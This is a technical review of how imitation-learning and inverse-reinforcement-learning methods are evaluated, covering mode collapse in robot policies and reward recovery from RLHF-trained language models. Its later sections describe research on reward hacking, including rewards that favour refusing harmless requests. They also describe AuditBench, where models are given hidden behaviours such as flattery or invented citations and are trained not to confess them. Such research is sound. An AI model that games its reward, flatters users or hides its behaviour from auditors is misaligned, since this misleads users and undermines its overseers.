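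The agent therefore never stops, and its modes are as follows.

| Cell the agent leaves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise | clockwise |
| True mode | A | A | B | B |
| Learner's mode | Y | X | X | Y |

The learner in the last row infers that the agent alternates between cell 4 and cell 2. It predicts every action with certainty, so its log-likelihood is 0, the highest possible. But under either pairing of the labels, only half of the steps are correct, and both rewards are in the wrong cells. A model with a single mode, "always go clockwise", also has a log-likelihood of 0.

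Inference with the true parameters scores 100% on this ring because the planted rule fixes where the switches happen. This score is an upper limit that no learner can be expected to reach, since the demonstrations fit cells 4 and 2 just as well as cells 3 and 1.

The ring also passes the check that the modes' policies differ in some cells the demonstrator visits, because in cell 1 mode A moves on and mode B stays. But the demonstrator never chooses an action in cell 1 while in mode B, so the difference never appears in the recordings. A designer should therefore count visits separately for each mode, and make sure that the demonstrator acts in some of the same cells under both modes and behaves differently there.

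Real methods show milder versions of this problem. When Sheng and colleagues added an explicit rule to PRISM for how one mode follows another, the log-likelihood stayed similar but the reward maps became harder to interpret. Two models can therefore predict about equally well but recover different rewards. Zhu and colleagues found that HIQL predicted actions better than dynamic IRL even when both had only one mode, probably because HIQL solves for the reward more exactly. So one switching method may have a higher log-likelihood than another for reasons unrelated to the switches.

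*CompILE* avoids the confusion by reporting how accurately the model reproduces the actions separately from how accurately it places the boundaries.

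## Does the imitator reproduce every mode in the demonstrations?

If an imitation method outputs only a policy, there are no mode labels to score. But a designer who knows which modes the demonstrations contain can run the policy many times and count how often each one appears. The policy may reproduce only one mode, or blend several into behaviour that no demonstrator showed.

### When the average is nobody's route

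Suppose half of the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), starting from the same place. Behavioural cloning commonly picks the action with the smallest average squared error. Steering left or right has an error of 0 for half of the demonstrations and $2^2 = 4$ for the other half, which averages 2. Driving straight ahead (0) has an error of 1 for all of them, so it fits best even though it hits the obstacle. Researchers call this mode averaging, and more demonstrations won't prevent it.

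Averaging can also fail when there is no obstacle. A robot arm can often reach the same point with quite different joint angles, and Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) that the average of two valid sets of angles may not be valid.

*ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) compares five types of policy that sample actions from a learned distribution with a regression policy, which always outputs a single best fit. The simulated task has one, two or four ways around an obstacle, with 400 demonstrations for each version. With two ways around, the sampling policies' success rate was 0.72 higher on average. The difference was close to zero with only one way around, and also when the average of the two paths reached the goal. This is a single-author preprint, and the confidence interval for the 0.72 runs from 0.32 to 0.93, but the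 pattern is what we would expect if the regression policy averages the demonstrated actions.

The effect of averaging also depends on how often the policy observes the state. On another obstacle task, a regression policy trained on squared error never succeeded when it carried out ten actions between observations, and always succeeded when it carried out two. A small drift to one side is probably enough to bring the robot to states where most demonstrators passed on that side, so the average action there no longer points at the obstacle. A robot that carries out ten actions between observations may hit the obstacle before it can correct its course.

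### Full marks with one mode

Mode collapse, in which a policy loses one of the modes in the demonstrations, is harder to notice than averaging modes because the policy can still complete the task. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target outline. If the block starts half a turn away from the target, rotating it clockwise works as well as rotating it counterclockwise. A policy that uses only one direction gets the same success rate, and the same return under a known reward, as a policy that uses both.

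Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, tested for collapse in diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action in several steps and can produce different actions from different noise. They trained ten policies, adding a mirror image of every demonstration to each training batch so that both directions were equally common. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its more common direction, and the policies still covered 95% of the target. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that all ten policies collapsed and in another that eight of them used a single direction in all 50 runs. The 97.6% average implies that the other two went in their more common direction in about 88% of runs, on average.

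The direction taken most often varied among the ten policies, so pooling their runs could show a fairly even mix and hide the collapse. A designer has to compute the shares separately for each trained policy.

Push-T has only two modes. Block-Push, another common test, has four, but a script produced its demonstrations, so they vary little and don't show how to recover from a mistake.

### D3IL

*Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024) presents D3IL, a benchmark in which people demonstrated each known mode about equally often. They controlled a simulated robot arm with a gamepad or, for the Stacking task, an augmented-reality set-up.

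| Task | What the robot does | Known modes | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | reaches a finish line past six obstacles | 24 routes | 96 |
| Aligning | pushes a hollow box into a target position and angle | 2 (from inside or outside) | 1,000 |
| Pushing | pushes two blocks into two target zones | 4 sequences | 2,000 |
| Sorting | pushes 2, 4 or 6 red and blue blocks into the box of their colour | up to 20 colour orders | about 1,600 with six blocks |
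| Stacking | stacks three different blocks | 6 orders | about 1,100 |

In Avoiding, people demonstrated each route four times, always from the same starting position. The objects in the other tasks start in different places each time. With six blocks, three of each colour, there are $6!/(3!\,3!) = 20$ possible colour orders. A program can identify from a finished run which route or order the robot used, so nobody had to write a reward function.

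The main score is behaviour entropy. If a policy uses mode $b$ in a share $p_b$ of its runs and there are $K$ modes, the score is

$$H = -\sum_{b=1}^{K} p_b \log_K p_b.$$

The score is 0 if the policy always uses the same mode and 1 if it uses all modes equally. With four modes and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is $0.7 \times 0.257 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 1.661 \approx 0.68$.

A policy that used three modes equally would score higher, at $\log_4 3 \approx 0.79$, even though it never used the fourth. In Zhang and colleagues' four-mode shoe-placing task, an ordinary diffusion policy had average shares of 37.8%, 37.8%, 24.4% and 0%, which gives an entropy of 0.78. A designer should therefore also report how many modes appeared at all.

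Even a policy without any randomness can score 1. Suppose Pushing had four equally common starting layouts, and the policy always used sequence 1 in the first layout, sequence 2 in the second, and so on. Each sequence would have a share of 0.25, but the policy would have no alternative in any given layout. Jia and colleagues therefore also define a conditional behaviour entropy, which runs the policy repeatedly from each starting state $s_0$, computes the entropy for that state and averages over $N$ states:

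$$H_{\text{cond}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s_0} H\big(p(\cdot \mid s_0)\big).$$

The policy in the example scores 0 on this measure.

A conditional score of 0 is a fault only if the demonstrators' choices didn't depend on the layout. Yang checked this for Aligning by predicting each demonstrator's choice from the five most similar demonstrations. The predictions were right 52.1% of the time, barely better than always guessing the more common choice (50.0%).

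The conditional measure also gives a perfect imitator less than 1 on average, because each starting state gets only a few runs. On Aligning there are eight, and an imitator that always succeeds and chooses inside or outside with equal probability often won't split them four and four. It would score about 0.90 on average. On Sorting with six blocks, where there are 20 runs for 20 possible orders, a perfect imitator would score about 0.82.

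### What the scores show

The table gives the success rate and entropy, averaged over six training runs, for several methods that received the exact object positions.

| Method | Avoiding | Aligning | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (BC-MLP) | 0.67 / 0 | 0.71 / 0 | 0.52 / 0 |
| Cloning with memory (BC-GPT) | 0.83 / 0 | 0.83 / 0 | 0.86 / 0 |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE-ACT) | 0.85 / 0.22 | 0.89 / 0.03 | 0.95 / 0.07 |
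| Clustered actions (BeT) | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.79 |
| Diffusion (DDPM-GPT) | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Diffusion (BESO) | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.87 |

Deterministic cloning repeats the same path from a fixed start, so its entropy is 0 at every success rate, and each trained policy either always reaches the line or never does. On Avoiding, the success rates of cloning with memory had a standard deviation of 0.408 between training runs, the value that five policies that always succeeded and one that always failed would give.

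The diffusion policies reached the line more than 90% of the time and used many routes. An entropy of 0.90 on Avoiding is what a policy would get by using about 17 of the 24 routes equally, since $24^{0.90} \approx 17$.

On Pushing, the variational autoencoder ranks first by success, at 0.95, but its entropy of 0.07 means it produced essentially one sequence for each layout.

No method sorted six blocks from exact positions more than 3% of the time, so the entropies on that task, all below 0.09, are weak evidence about diversity. Only completed runs appear to count, since methods that never succeed have an entropy of 0. At a success rate of 3%, 20 runs from one starting state produce 0.6 successes on average, and a state with a single success contributes an entropy of 0 however varied the policy's behaviour is. With camera images instead of positions, success rates rose to between 57% and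 75% and the highest entropy was 0.40, so the score is informative there.

### Why policies lose modes

A variational autoencoder policy receives the state and a random code that is supposed to select the mode. Datres and colleagues prove that to reproduce $K$ equally likely modes without error, the code must carry at least $\ln K$ nats of information about the action (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the four sequences in Pushing, that is 1.39 nats. The usual training objective penalises this information. If the penalty is too strong, the policy learns to ignore the code, which could explain VAE-ACT's low entropies.

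With a fixed sampling procedure, a diffusion policy's action is a continuous function of the noise, so if some noise values lead left and others lead right, some value in between leads straight ahead. Suppose the noise is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and the action changes by at most 10 per unit of noise. Moving from −1 (left) to +1 (right) then takes an interval of noise at least 0.2 wide. An interval of that width in the middle of the distribution contains about 8% of draws, which produce actions between the two modes. The policy can produce fewer of these actions by switching more sharply, which is harder to learn, or by moving the interval to where noise rarely falls, which leaves one mode with nearly all the draws.

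Zhang and colleagues blame part of the collapse on how training pairs noise with actions. Training usually pairs them at random, so similar noise goes with both left and right turns. They instead use the Hungarian algorithm to pair each action in a batch with nearby noise. On Push-T, the share of runs that took the rarer direction rose from 2.4% to 35%, and coverage of the target stayed at 95%.

On harder tasks, recovering modes lowered the success rate. In a task where a robot rotates an object to show its QR code, the new pairing recovered a fourth mode that the ordinary policy never used, but overall success fell from 86.7% to 73.3%. Attempts at the recovered mode succeeded only 40% of the time. Another difficult mode, which the new policy used four times as often as the ordinary policy did, contributed about as much to the drop.

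### Adding diversity to the policy or the data

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) presents MIMIC, a method meant to improve both success and diversity. A vision-language model takes eight demonstrations at a time and writes a phrase about what distinguishes each one. A diffusion policy learns to choose actions from the state and an encoding of the phrase. When the robot runs, a small generator supplies new encodings, or a user can type in the behaviour they want.

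MIMIC has one version tuned for success and one tuned for entropy. On Aligning, its baseline diffusion policy had a success rate of 0.66 and an entropy of 0.47. The version tuned for success scored 0.80 and 0.42, so it was less diverse than the baseline, while the version tuned for entropy beat the baseline on both measures with 0.72 and 0.61. However, a diffusion policy of the same type had reached 0.84 and 0.66 in D3IL's own tests, better than either version of MIMIC, so the baseline was evidently weak. Using a random vector in place of the phrase also beat the baseline, so some of the gain may not come from language.

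A designer can also ask how varied the demonstrations ought to be. Behaviour entropy measures the policy, whereas Geometric Entropy, from Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, measures the data before any training. It takes the parts of each demonstration where the arm moves freely through the air, resamples each path to 50 points, and shifts, rotates and scales the paths so that only their shape differs. If $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the independent directions in which the shapes vary, and $q_j$ is the share of the total that $\lambda_j$ accounts for, then

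$$H_G = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j + \ln \sum_j \lambda_j.$$

The first term grows with the number of ways in which the paths differ, and the second grows with how much they differ. The measure needs no list of known modes, but it can't distinguish two separate routes from a continuous spread of slightly different ones.

Luo and colleagues varied the diversity of scripted demonstrations by sending the arm through a waypoint on a circle above the target. For diffusion policies trained from scratch on two simulated tasks, success first rose with diversity and then fell. They argue that some variety helps the policy recover when it starts somewhere unfamiliar, but too much gives it conflicting actions to imitate in the same situation. With more demonstrations, success peaked at a lower level of diversity.

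Luo and colleagues call the inverted U consistent, which is too strong. On a real robot, it appeared for stacking cubes, but for putting a toy panda in a basket and opening a drawer, success only fell as diversity rose. Success also only fell for π0.5, the pretrained robot model. They suggest that these learners had already mastered the tasks well enough for extra variety to hinder them. This is plausible, but mastery can be interpreted flexibly, and they don't report using it to predict the result of a new task. They also measured only success, so their results don't show whether the policies reproduced the variety in the data.

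### Do diffusion policies succeed because they cover the modes?

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested the common explanation that diffusion policies succeed because they can represent several modes. It compared regression policies with flow policies, close relatives of diffusion policies that also turn noise into actions, on 28 benchmarks. Both kinds of policy used the same network architectures, and they did about equally well on most tasks. Flow policies had an advantage only on a few tasks that require high precision.

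One study looked for multiple modes at states where they should appear, such as the symmetric position in Push-T, and found a single cluster of actions. It also replaced each randomly sampled action with the average of 64 samples, which would fail badly if some samples went left and others right. Success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task.

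These tests show that the trained policies had one mode, but the data may have had more. Zhang and colleagues' policies also had a single mode on Push-T, even though they were trained on perfectly balanced data. The argument still holds for these benchmarks, because covering several modes can't explain the success of a policy that has collapsed onto one.

In another, less conclusive test, Pan and colleagues recorded new demonstrations from a policy without randomness, to remove any conflicting actions from the data, and retrained both types of policy. Flow policies still scored higher, 0.72 to 0.64, so conflicting actions can't explain the whole advantage, as they conclude. But on the original human data the scores were 0.78 and 0.58, so the advantage shrank from 0.20 to 0.08. Something about human demonstrations, possibly their variety, may account for more than half of the original advantage.

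D3IL's results mostly agree with those of Pan and colleagues. On Aligning and Pushing, cloning with memory succeeded about as often as the diffusion policy DDPM-GPT, despite having an entropy of 0. On Stacking, the diffusion policy placed one block successfully 90% of the time, against 24% for cloning with memory, but Stacking also demands precision.

D3IL's diffusion policies reproduced many modes, unlike those in the other two papers. One likely reason is that every demonstration in the Avoiding task starts from the same place and the state has only four numbers, so the learner sees conflicting actions in nearly identical states. Most benchmarks have large observations and few demonstrations, so the same state hardly ever occurs twice, and a regression policy can learn to go left in one state and right in a slightly different one. In Franka Kitchen, where a robot arm does four chores in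 varying order, Pan and colleagues found that regression policies produced about as many different orders as flow policies did.

### When every mode is worth having

The usual argument for keeping every mode is that the robot needs a fallback. Suppose the left route is blocked when the robot is deployed. A policy that has collapsed onto the left always fails, one that has collapsed onto the right always succeeds, and one that uses both equally succeeds half the time. If training is equally likely to collapse either way, the average success rate on one attempt is 50% with or without collapse, so the balanced policy has an advantage only when the robot can try again. If a failed attempt does no lasting harm, the balanced policy succeeds within three attempts 87.5% of the time, while the collapsed policies still average 50%.

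Zhang and colleagues make the fallback argument but didn't test it, because all the modes were feasible in their evaluation tasks. A designer who knows the modes could test it by blocking one at a time and giving the imitator several attempts.

An artificial stand-in for people needs all the modes for a different reason. Trivedi and colleagues hope to use such agents to test AI systems before they meet real users, and an agent that always behaves like the most common person would miss the problems that others run into. The agent must also use each mode as often as people do. If people use four routes in shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a faithful imitator has a behaviour entropy of 0.68, and one that scores 1 is a worse imitator. D3IL avoids this difficulty because its demonstrations are balanced, but with unbalanced ones the designer should compare the imitator's shares directly with those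 in the demonstrations.

If the robot only has to finish the job, reproducing every mode can be a waste. Yang's policy for Franka Kitchen selects a mode early and keeps to it, and a user can also choose the mode. When the policy selected the mode, it completed all four chores in 45% of episodes. In a smaller test with the mode fixed in advance, the rate ranged from 7% to 84% depending on the mode. Anyone who just wanted the chores done would use the best mode every time, which gives a behaviour entropy of 0.

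## Can a language model trained on a known reward serve as a test domain?

The demonstrators so far have been programs, people and mice that moved through some space. A language model, a neural network that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, can also be a demonstrator, with text as its behaviour. Developers often finish training it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second network, the reward model, learns from people's preferences between pairs of answers, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

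Researchers can build a benchmark by choosing a reward model, training a language model on it, and giving an IRL method only text that the language model writes. They can then compare the recovered reward with the original on any answer. Unlike a gridworld reward, a reward model can cover something as hard to formalise as helpfulness. But its reward is known in a weaker sense, because researchers can compute it for any answer but can't tell from the model's millions of parameters what it rewards in general. The reward model may also have flaws that nobody has noticed.

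### Text as states and actions

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state and the next token as the action, and the environment only appends that token. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action, so an episode lasts a single step. This is closer to how reward models work, since they score finished answers. It also simplifies the ambiguity in the reward, because potential shaping can then only add the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt.

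The demonstrator fits less neatly. A language model writes grammatical sentences because it trained on a huge amount of text long before RLHF, so its behaviour reflects much more than the reward. RLHF usually also includes a penalty, with a weight $\lambda$, for drifting away from the original model $\pi_0$. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability

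$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(R(x,y)/\lambda\right)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Boltzmann choice, except that an agent with no reward to pursue would behave like the original model instead of acting at random.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the trained model gives the first one 80% of the time. If the original model gave it 50% of the time, the rewards of the two answers differ by $\lambda \ln 4 \approx 1.39\lambda$. If the original model already gave it 80% of the time, the rewards are equal. The learner therefore needs text from both models, because the reward accounts only for the change between them.

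The one-step version leaves out conversations, where the user's replies would act as the environment. It also has no dynamics to change, so a designer has to vary the prompts instead of repeating a test like the disabled ant.

### Five recovered reward models

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, recover rewards from this relationship. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and they train a reward network to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability that a candidate is the right one is proportional to $\pi_E/\pi_0$, which equals $\exp(R/\lambda)/Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for all five candidates, it cancels, and the network can be fitted with

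$$P(i) = \frac{\exp \hat R(x,y_i)}{\sum_j \exp \hat R(x,y_j)}.$$

The best-fitting $\hat R$ is $R/\lambda$ plus an unknown constant for each prompt.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on five existing reward models, using Llama-2-7B as the original model each time. They also trained a new policy on each recovered reward, with the same starting point and settings as the model trained on the true reward, and had GPT-4 compare the two models' answers.

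| Reward model | Rank correlation with true reward | Pairs ranked the same way | Overlap of top 10% | Win rate of retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5 ± 2.2% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2 ± 1.9% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8 ± 2.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9 ± 2.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8 ± 2.5% |

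The paper's introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, but 0.89 is the highest of the five rank correlations. The unknown constants can also distort a correlation that pools answers to different prompts. Ranking pairs of answers to the same prompt avoids this.

These figures are hard to judge without a reference point. RLHF only approximates the optimum in the formula, so even a perfect account of the model's behaviour would not match the reward model exactly. A designer can measure this gap because a language model assigns a probability to any text. The designer computes $\lambda \ln(\pi_E/\pi_0)$ for each answer and correlates it, prompt by prompt, with the true reward. This correlation is a reference point for the learner's own, much like the best possible accuracy for a mode sequence. Beigi and colleagues had both models, so they could have added this with little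 extra work.

Correlation alone is not enough to judge a recovered reward, because the reward can match the true one on average and still differ where it matters most for training. The Mirage reward in the maze failed this way. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not always produce better language models.

The retrained policies won slightly less than half of the comparisons, whereas the original model won only 18.2%. This is good evidence that the recovered rewards work as training signals. It doesn't show that the answers are nearly indistinguishable, as Beigi and colleagues claim, because two models with quite different answers can also win half the comparisons each. Their measure of how far apart two models are, the KL divergence, was 0.046 between the original model and the one trained on the true reward, and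 retraining only reduced it to 0.024. The true reward was 2.15 for the original model, 4.41 for the retrained one and 4.55 for the model trained on the true reward. The retrained model therefore achieved 94% of the gain, a little below the 96–99% that they state.

Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, did slightly better than retraining on the recovered reward, with a win rate of 49.6% and a true reward of 4.52. A method can therefore pass the retraining check without producing a reward to examine. Beigi and colleagues accept this because they want a separate reward mainly to analyse it. The check also resembles training on a learned maze reward in the same maze, because the starting model and settings don't change. The test was also matched, because the demonstrators came from the kind of training the method assumes.

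### Detecting known flaws in a reward

Reward models often have flaws that a language model can exploit to raise its score without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. A designer who knows the flaw can grade methods for detecting the hacking. Beigi and colleagues used a synthetic case, in which a second "gold" reward stands in for true quality, and two others in which the reward favours long answers or refusals of harmless requests.

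They split each recovered reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each answer's reward is then approximately a sum of feature contributions. They take a few hundred answers known to be hacked and flag the features whose contribution to the reward on those answers is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. An answer's hacking score is the total contribution of the flagged features.

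A randomly chosen hacked answer scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 91% of the time in the synthetic case, 88% for length and 86% for refusals. Scoring answers by the flawed reward gave 68% to 72%. Simple rules, each designed for one flaw, gave 79% for length but only 58% and 63% for the other two.

The hacked examples show the method what to look for, so Beigi and colleagues somewhat overstate its independence when they say it finds these patterns without being told. They acknowledge that collecting the examples takes some prior knowledge of the flaw. They don't explain how they decided which test answers counted as hacked, so it's hard to say how much of the score reflects that decision.

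The synthetic case allows a stricter test because the designer can also measure whether a repair works. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the model with a penalty on the flagged features, the gold reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38 and the flawed reward fell from 5.38 to 4.79. If the penalty had only made the model worse at exploiting the flawed reward, the gap between the two rewards would have narrowed without the gold reward rising.

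A language model trained on a flawed reward doesn't always learn to exploit the flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models on biased rewards while also tracking a version of the reward without the bias. In most settings, the biased reward kept rising while the unbiased one stalled or fell. In two settings no hacking appeared, probably because the model rarely produced the behaviour that the bias favoured and so had little chance to discover that it was rewarded. A detector that reported those two biases in the trained models would be wrong, even though the reward model had them. Benchmark designers therefore need to check what the language model learned before treating its training reward as the correct answer.

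### Toxicity as the planted reward

Joselowitz and colleagues used a simpler reward two years earlier. They trained two language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, against a classifier that penalises toxic text. They then inferred a reward by giving the trained model's answers higher scores than the original model's.

The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic comments with an accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, slightly better than the true reward. This accuracy measures agreement with toxicity labels, so it doesn't show whether the method found the reward that trained the model. If it did, no recovered reward could score higher than the true one.

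In a smaller demonstration, where the model completes sentences with an adjective, Joselowitz and colleagues used the trained model's non-toxic outputs as good examples and the original model's toxic outputs as bad ones. Selecting examples by toxicity gives the learner information about which property matters, and somebody auditing an unfamiliar model couldn't do so without already knowing the objective.

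The retraining results also depend on whether RLHF worked in the first place. The table shows how often each model wrote toxic text on a set of risky prompts.

| Model | Before RLHF | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The smaller model is a reasonable test. The larger one barely learned to avoid toxic text, so a policy trained on a nearly useless reward could have come roughly as close to the 22.2%. Bou and colleagues avoided this problem with similar models, in most of which RLHF reduced toxic continuations from 12–26% to 2% or less.

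Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight rewards that classified comments about equally well but scored them differently. Some mostly punished toxic text and others mostly rewarded harmless text. The researchers suggest that each may reflect a different human preference. But all eight came from successive stages of a single training run on one known reward, so the variety is better evidence of ambiguity than of different preferences.

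Bou and colleagues keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one, and update it with five batches of data. A policy trained on the average reward after the first batch avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on later versions wrote sensible text and reduced toxicity about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. In a separate comparison, rewards from one round and from five rounds ranked 76.0% and 75.2% of pairs correctly, which is too close to distinguish them by accuracy.

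They also found that the distribution was much narrower after five rounds than after one, and concluded that less ambiguity remained. This argument is weak because exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. If both versions used all the data, the extra narrowing comes from the approximation, and if the one-round version used less, more data would explain it. A narrow distribution can also be centred on the wrong reward, and detecting that requires comparing it with the known reward.

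In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focus on the pairs of answers that the reward learned so far ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They report recovering the reward better than earlier IRL methods on the same kind of toxicity task.

### Planted behaviours

Researchers can also plant a behaviour without a reward model and ask an investigator to name it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this with 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. The investigator, another language model, questions the target and makes ten guesses. A third model decides whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. This isn't IRL, since the answer is a description instead of a reward function, but researchers can still check the result against a known answer.

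Before testing any investigator, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model through scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed that behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did. The two missing hacks show why this check is needed. A designer should also run the investigator without access to the target, because ten guesses at common quirks will sometimes include the right one.

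The score depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on conversations that showed it and others on invented documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method. Investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on the document-trained models with the milder method and 22.2% of the time on the conversation-trained models with the stronger one. One of the best tools, which has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, was especially effective on the document-trained models and raised success to 87% on those with the milder method. Text that resembles the training documents is a side channel, like the score on an Atari screen, and a model that developed the same behaviour in ordinary training wouldn't have it.

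Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a similar leak inside the network. They measured how narrow training changed the internal activity of 33 models on text unrelated to that training. An investigator given these differences identified the broad objective for 91% of the models. The best investigator that could only chat with the models, with 50 questions allowed, identified it for 39%. Broad training of the kind used for ordinary chat models left few or no such traces.

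Planted objectives therefore probably make some detection methods look better than they are, especially those that examine the model's internals. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, but some models then learned the planted facts less well. Training on a general reward model, as Beigi and colleagues did, is closer to ordinary practice, but nobody can then summarise the right answer in a sentence.

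### Prompts that the test leaves out

Two rewards can agree on every prompt in a test and differ elsewhere. A reward that penalises swear words and one that penalises hostility are hard to tell apart if all the hostile answers contain swearing. Joselowitz and colleagues checked that their recovered rewards fell when they added toxic words to a harmless sentence and rose when they removed them, but a reward based on a simple list of bad words would also pass. Polite insults, and sentences that quote a slur to condemn it, would separate the two rewards.

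Bou and colleagues propose using the spread of their distribution to flag prompts where the recovered reward can't be trusted. The spread distinguished answers to prompts with irrelevant inserted keywords from ordinary ones much better than a toxicity score did. It also correlated at 0.989 with an answer's distance from the training data. That correlation is nearly automatic because their reward is a weighted sum of features. Uncertainty about the weights counts for more when the features are large, so unusual answers nearly always get a large spread. The spread can therefore be used to detect unfamiliar answers, but not to determine whether the reward is wrong for them, and it would miss an error on familiar-looking text.

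A test can easily miss a rare condition in the reward. If the true reward follows a different rule on one prompt in 500, a random test set of 500 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. *AuditBench* includes a behaviour with a rare trigger, in which the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Investigators that could only chat with the model rarely found this behaviour. One tool made the model write the user's messages instead of its own, which produced users who claimed to work there. Investigators with that tool identified it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An IRL method that learns from a fixed set of prompts can't search for the trigger in this way. To keep the test fair, a designer who plants such a condition should put some of the prompts that trigger it in the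 demonstrations and hold others back for the test.
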